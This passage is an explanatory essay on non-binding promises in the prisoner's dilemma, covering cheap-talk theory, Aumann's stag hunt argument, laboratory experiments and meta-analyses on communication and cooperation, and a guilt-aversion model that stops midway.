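# Non-binding promises in the prisoner's dilemma: why they increase cooperation

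## The game, the promise and the prediction that talk changes nothing

The prisoner's dilemma is a two-player game in which each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Social scientists use it as the simplest model of a clash between individual and joint interest, such as when two partners in a project would each rather leave the work to the other, or when two rival firms would both profit if neither undercut the other. Game theorists predict that selfish players who meet only once will both defect, even if they first promise each other to cooperate, because nothing makes them keep the promise. Laboratory experiments often contradict this prediction. Agranov's survey *Communication in Games* describes a fairly strong consensus that communication raises cooperation in games of this kind.

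The game dates from early 1950, when Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, persuaded two colleagues to play it one hundred times in a row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry credits the story about prison sentences to the mathematician Albert Tucker, who wanted to make the idea accessible to an audience of psychologists. In the story, the police question two suspects separately, and each does better by confessing, no matter what the other does.

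### Why defecting always gains 4

Two players, Ann and Ben, each choose to cooperate or defect without seeing the other's choice. The table shows their earnings in dollars, with Ann's first.

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 12 |
| **Ann defects** | 12, 0 | 4, 4 |

If Ben cooperates, Ann earns 8 by cooperating and 12 by defecting. If Ben defects, she earns 0 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. Defecting earns her 4 more whatever Ben does, so it is her dominant strategy. Since the table is symmetric, it is Ben's dominant strategy too.

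If Ann defects, she earns 4 more and Ben earns 8 less, whichever choice Ben makes. The same holds for Ben, so each player does better by defecting. But when both defect, each gains 4 and loses 8, leaving them with 4 each instead of the 8 they would have earned if both had cooperated.

Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, meaning a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. A player who cooperates gains 4 by switching to defection, whether the other player cooperates or defects. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperation loses money.

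### Adding a promise

Suppose Ann and Ben can talk before they choose. Economists use the term cheap talk for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be enforced. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, add that such messages may still affect what the listener believes, which is the only way they could matter. A promise is a statement about what the speaker will do, and it becomes false if the speaker does something else. "I will cooperate" is a promise, but "it would be good if we both cooperated" is not, because Ann can say it and then defect without having said anything untrue.

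Suppose that Ann and Ben exchange any messages they like, over as many rounds as they like, and then choose at the same moment. Let *p* be the probability Ann assigns to Ben cooperating after they talk. She expects 8*p* if she cooperates and 12*p* + 4(1 − *p*) = 8*p* + 4 if she defects, so she expects to earn 4 more by defecting whatever the value of *p*. If a moving promise from Ben raises *p* from 0.1 to 0.9, her expected earnings rise from 0.8 to 7.2 if she cooperates and from 4.8 to 11.2 if she defects. The gain from defecting is still 4, so she has no more reason to cooperate than before.

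(The constant gain of 4 is a convenience of this table. In other prisoner's dilemmas the gain from defecting depends on what the other player does, so a promise can make it larger or smaller. It stays above zero in every case, and the argument needs nothing more.)

No equilibrium of the whole game, talk included, contains any cooperation. A strategy here is a full plan of what to say and what to choose after each conversation that might occur. Suppose that in some equilibrium Ann cooperates with some probability *q* greater than zero. If she sends the same messages but defects wherever she would have cooperated, Ben behaves as before, because he hears the same words and cannot see her choice. Ann earns 4 more each time she defects instead of cooperating, or 4*q* more on average. She gains by changing only her own plan, so the original plans were not an equilibrium. The same argument applies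 to Ben. Every equilibrium therefore ends in mutual defection, and each player earns 4, as they would have without talk.

In equilibrium both players defect, but they can say anything beforehand. They might both promise to cooperate, both announce that they will defect, or talk about something unrelated. Game theorists call an equilibrium "babbling" when the players ignore the messages. Agranov notes that every game with cheap talk has babbling equilibria, and that in some games talk also adds equilibria with better outcomes. Talk adds none in the prisoner's dilemma. The proof also doesn't require Ann to think that Ben is rational or selfish. Even if she were certain that he would cooperate, she would earn 4 more by defecting.

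### A game in which talk can help

Talk could change the outcome if the lone defector earned 6 instead of 12 and the other payoffs stayed the same. If Ben cooperated, Ann would earn 8 by cooperating and 6 by defecting, so she would want to cooperate. If Ben defected, she would still earn 4 by defecting and 0 by cooperating, so she would want to defect. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection would both be Nash equilibria, and both players would prefer mutual cooperation.

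Game theorists call this structure the stag hunt. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, traces it to Rousseau, who described hunters waiting for a deer, any one of whom would leave his post to chase a passing hare. The obstacle to cooperation in a stag hunt is doubt about the other hunter. If Ann thinks Ben will cooperate with probability *p*, she expects 8*p* from cooperating and 6*p* + 4(1 − *p*) from defecting, so she does better by cooperating when *p* is above two thirds. She should defect if she thinks the odds are even, but cooperate if a message from Ben persuades her that he is 90% likely to cooperate.

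Farrell and Rabin offer two tests for whether a listener should find a message persuasive. A message is self-committing if the speaker wants to carry it out once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. In their simplest example, two colleagues, Susan and Roberto, want to eat together and must pick one of several restaurants. Susan says she is going to a particular one. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, and then she will want to go there too, so the message is self-committing. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want him to believe it, because she would then eat alone, so the message is also self-signalling. Roberto therefore has good reason to believe her.

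Applied to the sentence "I will cooperate", the two tests depend on a single number, the payoff to a lone defector.

| Lone defector earns | Nash equilibria | Ben believes Ann: does she want to keep her word? | Ann plans to defect: does she want Ben to believe her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Both cooperate; both defect | Yes, 8 against 2 | No, she would earn 2 instead of 4 |
| 6 | Both cooperate; both defect | Yes, 8 against 6 | Yes, she would earn 6 instead of 4 |
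| 12 | Both defect | No, 8 against 12 | Yes, she would earn 12 instead of 4 |

With a payoff of 2, the promise is both self-committing and self-signalling. With a payoff of 6, it is self-committing, because Ann wants to keep her word if Ben believes her, but not self-signalling, because she would also want him to believe her if she were lying. With a payoff of 12, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, it is neither.

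### Aumann's argument and the reply

Theorists disagree about the middle row of the table. Robert Aumann analysed a stag hunt of this type in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). Two hunters earn 9 each if both hunt stag and 7 each if both hunt rabbits; if they split, the rabbit hunter earns 8 and the stag hunter nothing. A hunter who plans to hunt rabbits earns more if the other hunts stag (8 rather than 7), so he too will announce "I will hunt stag". The listener can therefore think, as Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) put it in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, "He would say that anyway." Since sincere and insincere hunters make the same announcement, Aumann concluded that an agreement to hunt stag "conveys no information about what the players will do".

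Farrell and Rabin wrote that they "see the force of Aumann's argument" but suspected that talk would do a good deal to get the hunters to choose the stag. They reasoned that listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a sentence and then ask whether the speaker has a motive to mislead. Treating every word as noise from the outset is logically consistent, but people who share a language don't behave that way. Farrell had also argued in 1988 that the order of events matters. Aumann's argument is compelling if a hunter first settles on rabbits and then picks words. The position is less clear if the hunter speaks first and decides afterwards, because a hunter who thinks the other believed the announcement now does best by honouring it.

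Two stag hunt experiments give conflicting evidence on the dispute. Clark and colleagues had 160 people in Manchester play ten rounds, each against a new opponent. In half the sessions, both players could announce an intention before choosing. In one version of the game, a player who made the safe choice earned the same whatever the other did, and so had no reason to mislead. When both players had announced the cooperative choice, more than 96% of choices were cooperative. In the other version, a safe player earned more if the opponent cooperated, as in Aumann's game, and the figure fell below 50%. The wording and frequency of the announcements hardly differed between the two versions, but people kept to them less when everyone had a motive to make them, as Aumann would have expected. Talk still produced some improvement over silence.

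Charness (1998), in *Pre-Play Communication and Credibility*, let only one player in each pair send a written message, again with payoffs that gave the sender a motive to mislead. Senders announced the cooperative choice in 315 of 330 cases, and when they did, they made that choice 94% of the time. Receivers cooperated just as often after such a message. Without messages, 35% of choices were cooperative. Charness then reversed the order, so that senders had to fix their choice before writing the message, and everyone knew this. Consistent with Farrell's distinction, cooperation after a cooperative message dropped to about half, and the results no longer differed statistically from those without messages.

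Riskiness does not explain why Clark's and Charness's results differ, because in Clark's second game and the riskiest of Charness's three, a player must be at least seven-eighths sure that the other will cooperate before cooperating has the higher expected payoff. The clearest difference in design is that both players sent messages simultaneously in Clark's experiment while only one did in Charness's, though the subjects and procedures also differed. The stag hunt evidence therefore supports Aumann's point that a motive to mislead can weaken a message, and Farrell and Rabin's point that the message can still have an effect.

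Theorists have since made Aumann's suspicion more formal by letting the speaker have private information. Baliga and Morris (2002), in *Co-ordination, Spillovers, and Cheap Talk*, consider two firms deciding whether to invest, where investing pays only if both do it. The second firm's costs are known to be low. The first firm's are low with probability 4/5 and otherwise so high that it will never invest. Without talk the second firm stays out, since it expects to lose 10 even if the first firm invests whenever its costs are low. Baliga and Morris show that whether the first firm can solve this problem by stating its costs depends on a small side effect, the amount that one firm's investment adds to the other's profit or takes from it. When the side effect is a loss of 1, a high-cost firm prefers that its partner stay out, so it admits to high costs. The second firm can therefore believe a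 claim of low costs, and both invest when the first firm makes one. When the side effect is a gain of 1, a high-cost firm wants its partner to invest anyway and also claims to have low costs. The second firm can no longer rely on the claim, so nobody invests, even though joint investment is now more profitable.

Lo (2007), in *Language and Coordination Games*, reaches a similar result by assuming that listeners either take words literally or ignore them. If a game passes both of Farrell and Rabin's tests, this assumption guarantees that the players coordinate on the speaker's preferred equilibrium. But if the speaker always wants the same response from the listener, the assumption rules out almost nothing, because speakers say "I will invest" whatever they intend to do, and a listener who hears it may reasonably be hopeful or wary.

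### Why the promise fails in the prisoner's dilemma

Aumann and his critics have no reason to disagree when the game is a prisoner's dilemma. If Ann says "I will cooperate" and Ben believes her and cooperates, she earns 12 by breaking her word and 8 by keeping it, so the promise is not self-committing. It is not self-signalling either, because Ann wants Ben to believe her even if she plans to defect, when his cooperation would raise her payoff from 4 to 12. Farrell's point about order does not apply here, because it relied on a speaker who does best by keeping a promise that the listener has accepted, and Ann always does better by breaking hers.

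Farrell and Rabin reach the same conclusion with slightly different payoffs. They add that a believable promise would not be enough to make Ben cooperate, because he earns more by defecting even if he is sure that Ann will cooperate.

Suppose Ben would cooperate if he were confident in Ann, and that some people in Ann's position are trustworthy. Her promise still does not help him tell whether she is one of them because, as in the difficulty Aumann identified, trustworthy and untrustworthy players alike want him to cooperate. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (2025) proves this for a related game, in which a sender can transmit one of two free messages before both sides act. Some senders will always act aggressively, others will not, and all of them prefer a cooperative receiver. In every equilibrium of the type the paper studies, the messages carry no information. However, a very small cost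 of sending a message makes the messages partly informative if it is higher for one kind of sender than another. In a real conversation, such a cost might be a blush or discomfort at lying.

### What the prediction assumes

The prediction that talk changes nothing relies on the dominance argument and assumes that the players play once, that nothing outside the game rewards or punishes their choices, and that each cares only about their own money.

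It matters that the game is played only once, because the prospect of meeting again can give even a selfish player a reason to keep a promise. Suppose that after each round Ann and Ben will meet again with probability *d*, and that each intends to cooperate until the other defects and then to defect forever. Cooperating throughout earns 8 a round, or 8/(1 − *d*) in total. Defecting now earns 12 in this round and 4 in every later one, or 12 + 4*d*/(1 − *d*) in total. Cooperating earns at least as much whenever *d* is one half or more. Aumann's Nobel lecture (2005) describes how the theory of repeated games explains trust, loyalty and altruism among entirely selfish players in this way. This explanation doesn't apply to a one-shot game, because the players will not play each other again. Experimenters approximate a one-shot game with anonymity and changing partners. Charness, for instance,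 drew new pairs at random every round, never told anyone who their partner was, and gave everybody the same black pen so that no one could see who was writing a message.

Outside consequences work much like a second meeting. Farrell and Rabin observe that real prisoners might change the game by threatening to kill whoever talks, and that this may be why the standard story keeps them in separate cells. Milder sanctions would also work. If Ben could sue Ann or tell her friends, and she expected to lose more than 4 as a result, she would keep her word for purely selfish reasons. An anonymous laboratory session prevents most of these consequences.

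The assumption about money is harder to satisfy. An experimenter controls how many dollars Ann receives, but not whether she minds lying or is glad that Ben did well. Farrell and Rabin remarked that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should, but they chose to model a "ruthless" speaker who tells the truth only when doing so is in the speaker's interest.

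### Money and utility

The material payoff of a game is the money a player receives. Utility covers everything the player cares about, including money. The dominance argument is about utility, so the table at the start of this section yields a prediction only if we assume that utility equals material payoff. Many game theorists therefore defend the argument by saying that a player who dislikes breaking promises is not in a prisoner's dilemma, even if the dollar amounts fit one.

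Suppose that breaking a promise feels as bad to Ann and Ben as losing 5 dollars, and that both have promised to cooperate. The amounts of money are the same as before, but the utilities are these:

| | Ben cooperates | Ben defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann cooperates** | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| **Ann defects** | 7, 0 | −1, −1 |

Cooperating is now the dominant strategy, since Ann does better by cooperating whether Ben cooperates (8 against 7) or defects (0 against −1). The theorem still holds but does not apply here, because its premise that defecting always gives a higher payoff is false for these two people. The promise is also no longer cheap talk, since sending it can lower the sender's payoff. Farrell and Rabin suggest something related in a footnote, where they write that empirical studies indicate that people playing for moderate stakes treat the prisoner's dilemma as a coordination game, wanting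 to cooperate if the other does and not otherwise. Someone who values reciprocity would see the game this way.

The defence is logically correct, but it means the theory can't predict whether a promise will work until someone specifies the utilities. If the discomfort of breaking a promise is worth 5 to Ann, she cooperates. If it is worth 3, defecting still leaves her 1 better off, so she defects. The dollar payoffs are the same in both cases, so we can't predict her choice from them alone.

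A dislike of breaking promises can explain cooperation only if its strength is specified before the players choose. If it is inferred from their choices, it fits every possible result. When defecting would gain each player 4 dollars, Ann's cooperation is taken to show that she dislikes breaking her word more than losing 4 dollars, and Ben's defection that he dislikes it less. Suppose instead that a player always dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing 5 dollars. That player should keep the promise when defecting would gain 4 dollars and break it when defecting would gain 6, which an experimenter can test by raising the payoff.

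## What experiments find when players can make promises

Psychologists began testing the prediction in the late 1950s. Morton Deutsch published one of the first studies, *Trust and suspicion*, in 1958, and James Loomis published a study of communication and the development of trust in 1959. In *Unenforced commitments in "cooperative" and "noncooperative" non-constant-sum games*, Radlow and Weidner (1966) studied promises that nobody would enforce. According to Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, researchers have known since that period that communication raises cooperation.

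Much of the early work is poor evidence about one-shot games, because the same two people usually played each other many times. In *Social Dilemmas*, Dawes (1980) thought there might be over 1,000 experiments of this type, most with very small payoffs. For example, in *Sex and communication effects in a mixed-motive game* (Gibbs, 1982), 60 British pairs played 180 rounds each. Some pairs could never talk, some could talk before the first round, some after round 31 and some throughout. Pairs who could talk throughout cooperated significantly more. But with so many rounds to come, even a selfish player had reason to keep a promise.

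Dawes, McTavish and Shaklee removed this difficulty in 1977 by having groups of eight play a game only once. Each member earned $2.50 if everyone cooperated and nothing if everyone defected. A player always earned $8.00 more by defecting than by cooperating, so a lone defector earned $10.50. Social scientists call games with this structure social dilemmas, and the prisoner's dilemma is the two-player case. In groups that discussed the choice beforehand, 72% of players cooperated, compared with 31% in groups that did not. Phillip Bonacich had found even higher rates, 93% and 94%, in two experiments with groups of five who could talk, but he ran no silent groups for comparison.

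### How large the effect is

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, estimate the size of the effect. *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Sally, 1995) used 130 experimental treatments from 37 studies to estimate how cooperation varied with features such as the gain from cooperating, the number of rounds and the students' field of study. *Not Just Babble* (Bochet and Putterman, 2004) reports that face-to-face communication had the strongest effect of all the features Sally examined, and that cooperation was significantly higher when the experimenter suggested that players might make promises. This could mean that talking increases cooperation because it lets players make promises, but an experimenter who suggests promising may also be hinting at how players ought to behave.

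Balliet combined 45 comparisons and found that players who could talk cooperated more than players who could not, with an average effect of *d* = 1.01. This means the two groups' averages differed by about one standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary. If cooperation follows a bell curve, the average player who could talk cooperated more than about 84% of those who could not.

The last column of this table converts each of Balliet's figures into a cooperation rate, which is easier to picture in a game with only two choices. This standard statistical conversion assumes that 30% of players cooperate when they can't communicate.

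| Form of communication | *d* | Cooperation, if 30% cooperate in silence |
|---|---|---|
| All forms together | 1.01 | 73% |
| Face-to-face discussion | 1.21 | 79% |
| Written messages | 0.46 | 50% |

Communication increased cooperation more in larger groups, so the overall average probably overstates its effect on two players. In repeated games, whether people talked before or during the game made no significant difference.

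Jin, Spadaro and Balliet (2024), in *Institutions and Cooperation*, analyzed a much larger set of results from six decades of research on prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games. In a public goods game, each member of a group decides how much money to put into a common fund, which the experimenter multiplies and divides equally among all members, whether or not they contributed. Jin and colleagues first compared 2,340 cooperation rates across studies, covering almost 230,000 participants. They then examined 909 effects from experiments that varied a feature of the game within a single study. Of the nine features they considered, communication and sanctions (rewards and punishments for what players did) raised cooperation most.

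The comparison across studies measures effects in log-odds. The odds of cooperation are the share of players who cooperate divided by the share who defect, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds. The supplement to *Institutions and Cooperation* reports a coefficient of 0.87 for communication, which multiplies the odds by about 2.4. If 30% of players cooperate without communication, the odds are 0.43, and communication raises them to 1.02, a cooperation rate of about 50%. The same coefficient would raise a rate of 10% to 21%.

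Converted to *d*, 0.87 is roughly 0.48, which is less than half of Balliet's average and close to the figure for written messages. Some of the gap could arise because the two analyses measure different things. Balliet's effect sizes measure the difference in cooperation between players who could communicate and players who could not. In the analysis across studies, the experiments with and without communication also differed in other ways. Its statistical model explains only about an eighth of the variation in cooperation.

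The communication coefficient also depends on how sharply the players' interests conflict. Jin and colleagues measure this with the K index, which is the gain from mutual cooperation over mutual defection divided by the difference between the highest and lowest payoffs. In Ann and Ben's game, K is (8 − 4)/(12 − 0), or one third. A higher K means less conflict, and players cooperate more. But communication adds less when K is high. The interaction between K and communication is −0.70, though this estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.24 to −0.15. If a lone defector earned 20 instead of 12, K would fall from 0.33 to 0.20 and the communication coefficient would rise by about 0.09.

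Because of this interaction, 0.87 is the effect of communication only when K is zero in the model. If Jin and colleagues measured K as a distance from its average, as researchers often do in such models, 0.87 applies to a game with average conflict. If they used K as it stands, 0.87 applies to an extreme game in which mutual cooperation pays no more than mutual defection, and the coefficient for Ann and Ben's game would be 0.87 − 0.70/3, or about 0.64, which would raise cooperation from 30% to 45%. Under either reading, communication increases cooperation, and the effect is larger when the temptation to defect is stronger.

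These averages include one-shot and repeated games, pairs and larger groups, and long discussions as well as single messages. They show that communication usually raises cooperation, but not which part of communication causes the increase.

### Conversation about something else

People who have talked to each other may cooperate because they feel friendlier or less anonymous. If so, any pleasant conversation should have the same effect as discussing the game. Dawes and his colleagues tested this in 1977 by having some groups discuss an unrelated topic. They counted these groups with those that did not communicate, and 31% of players in the combined set cooperated.

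*How communication increases interpersonal cooperation in mixed-motive situations* reports a later pair of experiments that made the same comparison in a two-player game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma with a third option. Communication about the task raised cooperation, but communication about something else did not. So contact between the players is not enough to raise cooperation, at least in the small amounts that a laboratory session allows.

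The second experiment in the same paper separated sending a message from receiving one. Cooperation rose both among people who sent a message about the task and among people who received a cooperative one, so an account of promises has to explain the listener's behaviour as well as the speaker's. The researchers attributed both effects to norms of fairness and trust that the messages brought to mind. Their evidence is a mediation analysis, a statistical method that checks whether people who were more affected by the messages also reported stronger norms. It cannot rule out that something else caused both.

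### Ready-made messages

One way to test whether talk works because players say what they will do is to limit messages to that statement. Such messages are often enough in games where the players mainly need to coordinate, but the results for the prisoner's dilemma are much weaker. Agranov describes an experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues on the battle of the sexes, a game in which two players want to make the same choice but disagree about which one. The players coordinated 48% of the time without messages and 95% of the time when one randomly selected player could announce an intended choice.

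In the stag hunt in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), senders nearly always kept to their announcements. Charness used the prisoner's dilemma to test whether they had simply felt bound by what they had written. Students in Barcelona played ten rounds under the same anonymous procedure. The sender in each pair completed the sentence "I intend to play" with one of the two choices before either player chose. Two cooperators earned 90 points each, and two defectors earned 70 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 120 and the cooperator 10.

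Senders announced that they would cooperate in 71 of 90 cases, but did so in only 7 of them. Receivers cooperated in 6 of those 71 cases, and in 3 of the 19 cases where senders announced that they would defect, so the cooperative message did not raise cooperation. Both players cooperated in 2 of the 90 pairs. Charness concluded that the senders did not feel bound by their messages. The experiment had no version of the prisoner's dilemma without messages, so it does not show whether people would have cooperated even less without them, though a cooperation rate of 10% left little room for a lower one.

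Duffy and Feltovich (2000), in *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?*, compared the game with and without messages. Groups of 20 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, played ten rounds and met each opponent exactly once. In the version with messages, from the second round on, the computer selected one player in each pair to send a message naming the choice they intended to make. Players were told that the message was not binding. Two cooperators earned 70 points each and two defectors 40, while a lone defector earned 80 and the cooperator 10. Players cooperated in 22% of choices without messages and 40% with them.

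Messages also helped predict what senders would do. Players who announced cooperation cooperated 51% of the time, compared with 15% for those who announced defection. Receivers cooperated 50% of the time after a cooperative message and 16% after a message announcing defection. Even after a cooperative message, however, a receiver could expect to earn more by defecting (61 points) than by cooperating (41 points), given how senders behaved.

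Messages may have raised cooperation by less than the difference between 22% and 40%. Nobody could send a message in the first round, but players in the message sessions cooperated in 41 of 80 choices, compared with 36 of 100 in the silent sessions. These players were therefore already more cooperative before they could use messages, either by chance or because some had played other games with messages earlier in the session. In the later rounds, players cooperated in 39% of choices with messages and 21% without. Receivers, who had announced nothing, cooperated as often overall as senders.

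The payoffs may explain why a ready-made message had some effect in Pittsburgh but hardly any in Barcelona. Defecting against a cooperator earned a player an extra 30 points in Charness's Barcelona game, worth about 20 cents, and an extra 10 points in Duffy and Feltovich's Pittsburgh game, worth about 10 cents on average. Mutual cooperation paid 13 cents more than mutual defection in Barcelona and 30 cents more in Pittsburgh. The K index is 0.18 for Charness's game and 0.43 for Duffy and Feltovich's. A player willing to give up to 15 cents to avoid breaking a promise would keep it to a cooperative partner in Pittsburgh but break it in Barcelona. Other differences between the experiments, such as the students and the wording of the messages, could also have contributed.

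This contrast is the opposite of the pattern in the meta-analysis by Jin and colleagues, where communication helped more when conflict was greater. Both findings could hold if strong temptation makes a bare statement of intent ineffective but leaves more room for a real conversation to increase cooperation. This explanation is a guess, because one side of the comparison has only two experiments.

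Bochet and Putterman tested whether the word "promise" would make a ready-made message more effective. Brown University students played a public goods game in anonymous groups of four, which stayed together for ten rounds. Each player received 10 experimental dollars per round and chose how many to put into a common fund. The experimenter multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it equally, so each dollar contributed returned only 40 cents to the contributor. Players earned 16 dollars each per round if everyone contributed everything, and 10 if nobody contributed.

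In one version, players could type the amount they might contribute and revise it for up to 90 seconds after seeing the others' numbers. Average contributions were no higher than without messages, but groups differed more widely, with the most cooperative contributing more than the most cooperative silent groups and the least cooperative contributing less than their silent counterparts. Groups whose members contributed less than they had announced in the first four rounds also contributed less later, by 95 cents for each dollar of average shortfall. Broken trust may explain this, but groups with more selfish members would show the same pattern even if nobody minded being misled.

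In another version, players could follow the numbers with the statement "I promise to contribute" and an amount, or choose a statement declining to promise. Contributions still did not differ significantly from those without messages. Bochet and Putterman suspected that their instructions had weakened the promises. To prevent misunderstanding, they told players that the computer would let them enter a different amount from the one they had promised, and in every session some participants chuckled or raised their eyebrows at this point.

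The promises did help when players could also punish each other by paying 25 cents to take a dollar from another member's earnings. Contributions were higher than with punishment alone, a difference that would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Players who broke a promise were punished more than players who contributed less than the number they had typed. Breaking a promise could therefore cost players money, so the result does not show that promises work without punishment. But players seem to have treated a promise as more than a forecast, since they spent their own money to punish those who broke one.

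In an earlier experiment with Talbot Page, Bochet and Putterman let some groups talk face to face and others write freely to each other in an anonymous chat room. Contributions came close to the maximum in both, and the difference between them was not statistically significant. Players in that game therefore did not need to see or hear each other to cooperate. The smaller effect of written messages in the experiments that Balliet reviewed may be partly due to limits that some of those experiments placed on what players could write.

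With free text, unlike a menu of messages, players can explain the dilemma to someone who has not understood it, propose a plan, ask for a commitment, appeal to fairness and judge from the replies whether the others mean what they say. Bochet and Putterman list most of these possibilities, but their experiments do not separate them. Agranov reports a similar finding from Wang and Houser's study of a pure coordination game, where free messages improved coordination because they conveyed attitudes as well as intentions. A ready-made message that conveyed both worked as well as free text, and a message that conveyed only one was less effective.

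### Fear for one's reputation and the wish to please the experimenter

Players may keep their promises for selfish reasons that the payoff table leaves out. In face-to-face experiments, defectors have to leave the room with the people they cheated. Dawes quotes participants in the 1977 experiment warning each other that a defector would "have to live with it the rest of your life". Some people asked to leave by the back door to avoid those who had double-crossed them. In Bonacich's groups, players joked about pushing a defector down the stairs or writing to the student newspaper. When Dawes and his colleagues made choices public in a trial session, three defectors stayed behind until the cooperators had presumably gone.

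These remarks suggest that some people in such groups cooperated out of fear. Fear of the other players cannot explain the chat room results or those of Duffy and Feltovich, because the players there did not know whom they were playing. The Pittsburgh players also met each opponent only once. But the experimenter could see what everyone did, so participants might keep their promises because they want the experimenter to think well of them, or because they guess that the experimenter is hoping for cooperation.

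To test whether people keep promises to impress the experimenter, researchers can compare single-blind payment, where the experimenter can learn who made which choice but other participants cannot, with double-blind payment, where the experimenter cannot learn this either. If this explanation is right, messages should raise cooperation under single-blind payment but much less under double-blind payment.

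Deck, Servátka and Tucker (2013), in *An examination of the effect of messages on cooperation*, compared cooperation with and without messages under both single-blind and double-blind payment. Messages did not raise cooperation under either procedure, and the payment procedure had no effect on overall cooperation. Because messages had no effect even under single-blind payment, the experiment could not show whether hiding choices from the experimenter would remove such an effect, as the reputational explanation predicts.

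An earlier working paper by the same researchers, *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"*, reached a firmer conclusion. It repeated, under double-blind conditions, a trust game in which Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg had found that promises raised cooperation. In a trust game, the first player decides whether to rely on the second, who can then share the gain or keep it. The results did not differ statistically from the original ones, and the researchers took this as strong evidence that people kept promises for internal reasons. However, they were comparing their own participants with those in Charness and Dufwenberg's experiment. The published study is the better test because it made all its comparisons within a single design, and it leaves the question open.

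In an older thesis by Gibbs, talk increased cooperation in several experiments but had no significant effect when the experimenter left the room. This is only weak support for the reputational explanation, because talk also had no effect on a group of American students who played with the experimenter present. The experiments used a long repeated game and fairly few pairs, so a missing effect could easily be due to chance.

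In Charness's prisoner's dilemma, senders broke 64 of their 71 promises to cooperate, even though the experimenters collected both the written messages and the decision forms. This is a reason to doubt that the wish to please the experimenter does much to make people keep ready-made promises. It could matter more after a conversation, when breaking a promise would look worse, and no experiment described here rules that out.

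### What an explanation has to account for

Many people respond to the messages in a one-shot game, although selfish players would ignore them. In Duffy and Feltovich's experiment, messages increased cooperation among strangers who met once, could not identify each other and knew the messages were not binding. Future meetings or angry partners cannot explain this result, though they may explain part of the larger effect in face-to-face groups.

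The explanation must also account for people who break their word. More than a quarter of players defected after open discussion in the 1977 experiment, as did about half of those who announced cooperation in Pittsburgh and nine in ten of those who announced it in Barcelona. Either people differ in how much a promise matters to them, or a large enough temptation can outweigh a promise, or both.

The content of the talk also matters. Conversation about another topic did not increase cooperation. In the public goods game, typed numbers and promises picked from a menu did not increase it either, while free discussion of the game produced nearly full cooperation. A simple dislike of breaking one's word would apply to any clear promise, so it does not by itself explain why a promise in one's own words is more binding than one chosen from a list.

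Finally, players respond to promises they receive. Half of the receivers in Pittsburgh cooperated after reading a cooperative message. They had promised nothing themselves, so they cannot have cooperated because they felt bound by their own promise. They may not have wanted to disappoint a partner who seemed to be counting on them, or they may have wanted to cooperate with anyone likely to do the same.

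## The guilt explanation: not wanting to disappoint the other player

Supporters of the guilt explanation think a promise works only by changing what the other player expects. If Ann tells Ben that she will cooperate, he begins to count on it. She knows this, so she would feel guilty about letting him down by defecting. Economists call this guilt aversion, a dislike of giving others less than one believes they expected. On this view, Ann would feel just as guilty about defecting if Ben had come to expect her cooperation for some other reason. If she knew that he didn't believe her promise, she could break it without guilt.

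The guilt explanation comes from psychology. Roy Baumeister, Arlene Stillwell and Todd Heatherton argued in 1994 that people typically feel guilty about hurting someone they have a relationship with or failing to meet that person's expectations, and that they change their behaviour to avoid the feeling. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) connected this idea to promises and tested it in a trust game. *Guilt in Games* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2007) defined guilt in a way that applies to any game.

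### Utility that depends on beliefs

Ordinary game theory attaches a utility to each outcome. When breaking a promise felt as bad to Ann as losing 5 dollars, being the lone defector was worth 7 to her, whatever Ben expected. Guilt does not fit this scheme because it depends on what Ben expected. Ann earns 12 and Ben earns 0 whether or not he trusted her, but she should feel worse if he did.

John Geanakoplos, David Pearce and Ennio Stacchetti introduced psychological games in 1989 to handle such cases. In these games, a player's utility depends on what people believe as well as on what they do. *Belief-Dependent Motivations and Psychological Game Theory* (Battigalli and Dufwenberg, 2020) gives the example of a traveller who takes a taxi in a foreign country and will never see the driver again. She feels guilty if the driver gets less than he expected. If each dollar of his disappointment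 bothers her more than losing a dollar of her own, she tips exactly what she thinks he expects. Her best tip therefore changes with her second-order belief, which is her belief about what he expects, even if her money and the rules of the situation stay the same.

The formula for what Battigalli and Dufwenberg call simple guilt is

*Ann's utility = Ann's money − θ × (what Ben expected to earn − what Ben earned)*

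The bracket counts as zero if Ben earned at least as much as he expected. θ (theta) measures Ann's sensitivity to guilt. If θ is 0, she cares only about her own money, and if it is 1, she minds each dollar of Ben's disappointment as much as losing a dollar herself. The original 2007 version counts only the disappointment Ann caused, but both versions lead to the same choices.

### When guilt is strong enough

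Suppose Ann thinks that Ben plans to cooperate and expects her to cooperate with probability *q*. He then expects to earn 8*q*. If she cooperates, he earns 8 and she feels no guilt. If she defects, he earns 0, so his disappointment is 8*q* and her guilt lowers her utility by 8θ*q*. Defecting also earns her 4 more dollars than cooperating. She therefore does at least as well by cooperating when 8θ*q* is at least 4, which means θ*q* is at least 0.5.

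With θ = 1, Ann cooperates if she thinks Ben considers her at least 50% likely to cooperate. With θ = 0.5, she cooperates only if she thinks he is certain she will, and with any lower θ she always defects.

In an equilibrium of a psychological game, players' beliefs about each other must be correct, and each must choose what is best given those beliefs. If θ is 0.5 or more for both players, two such outcomes are these:

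- Both cooperate, and each expects it. Then *q* is 1, defecting would gain 4 dollars and cost at least 4 in guilt, and neither player gains by switching.
- Both defect, and each expects it. Then *q* is 0, defecting disappoints nobody, and a player who switched to cooperation would lose 4 dollars.

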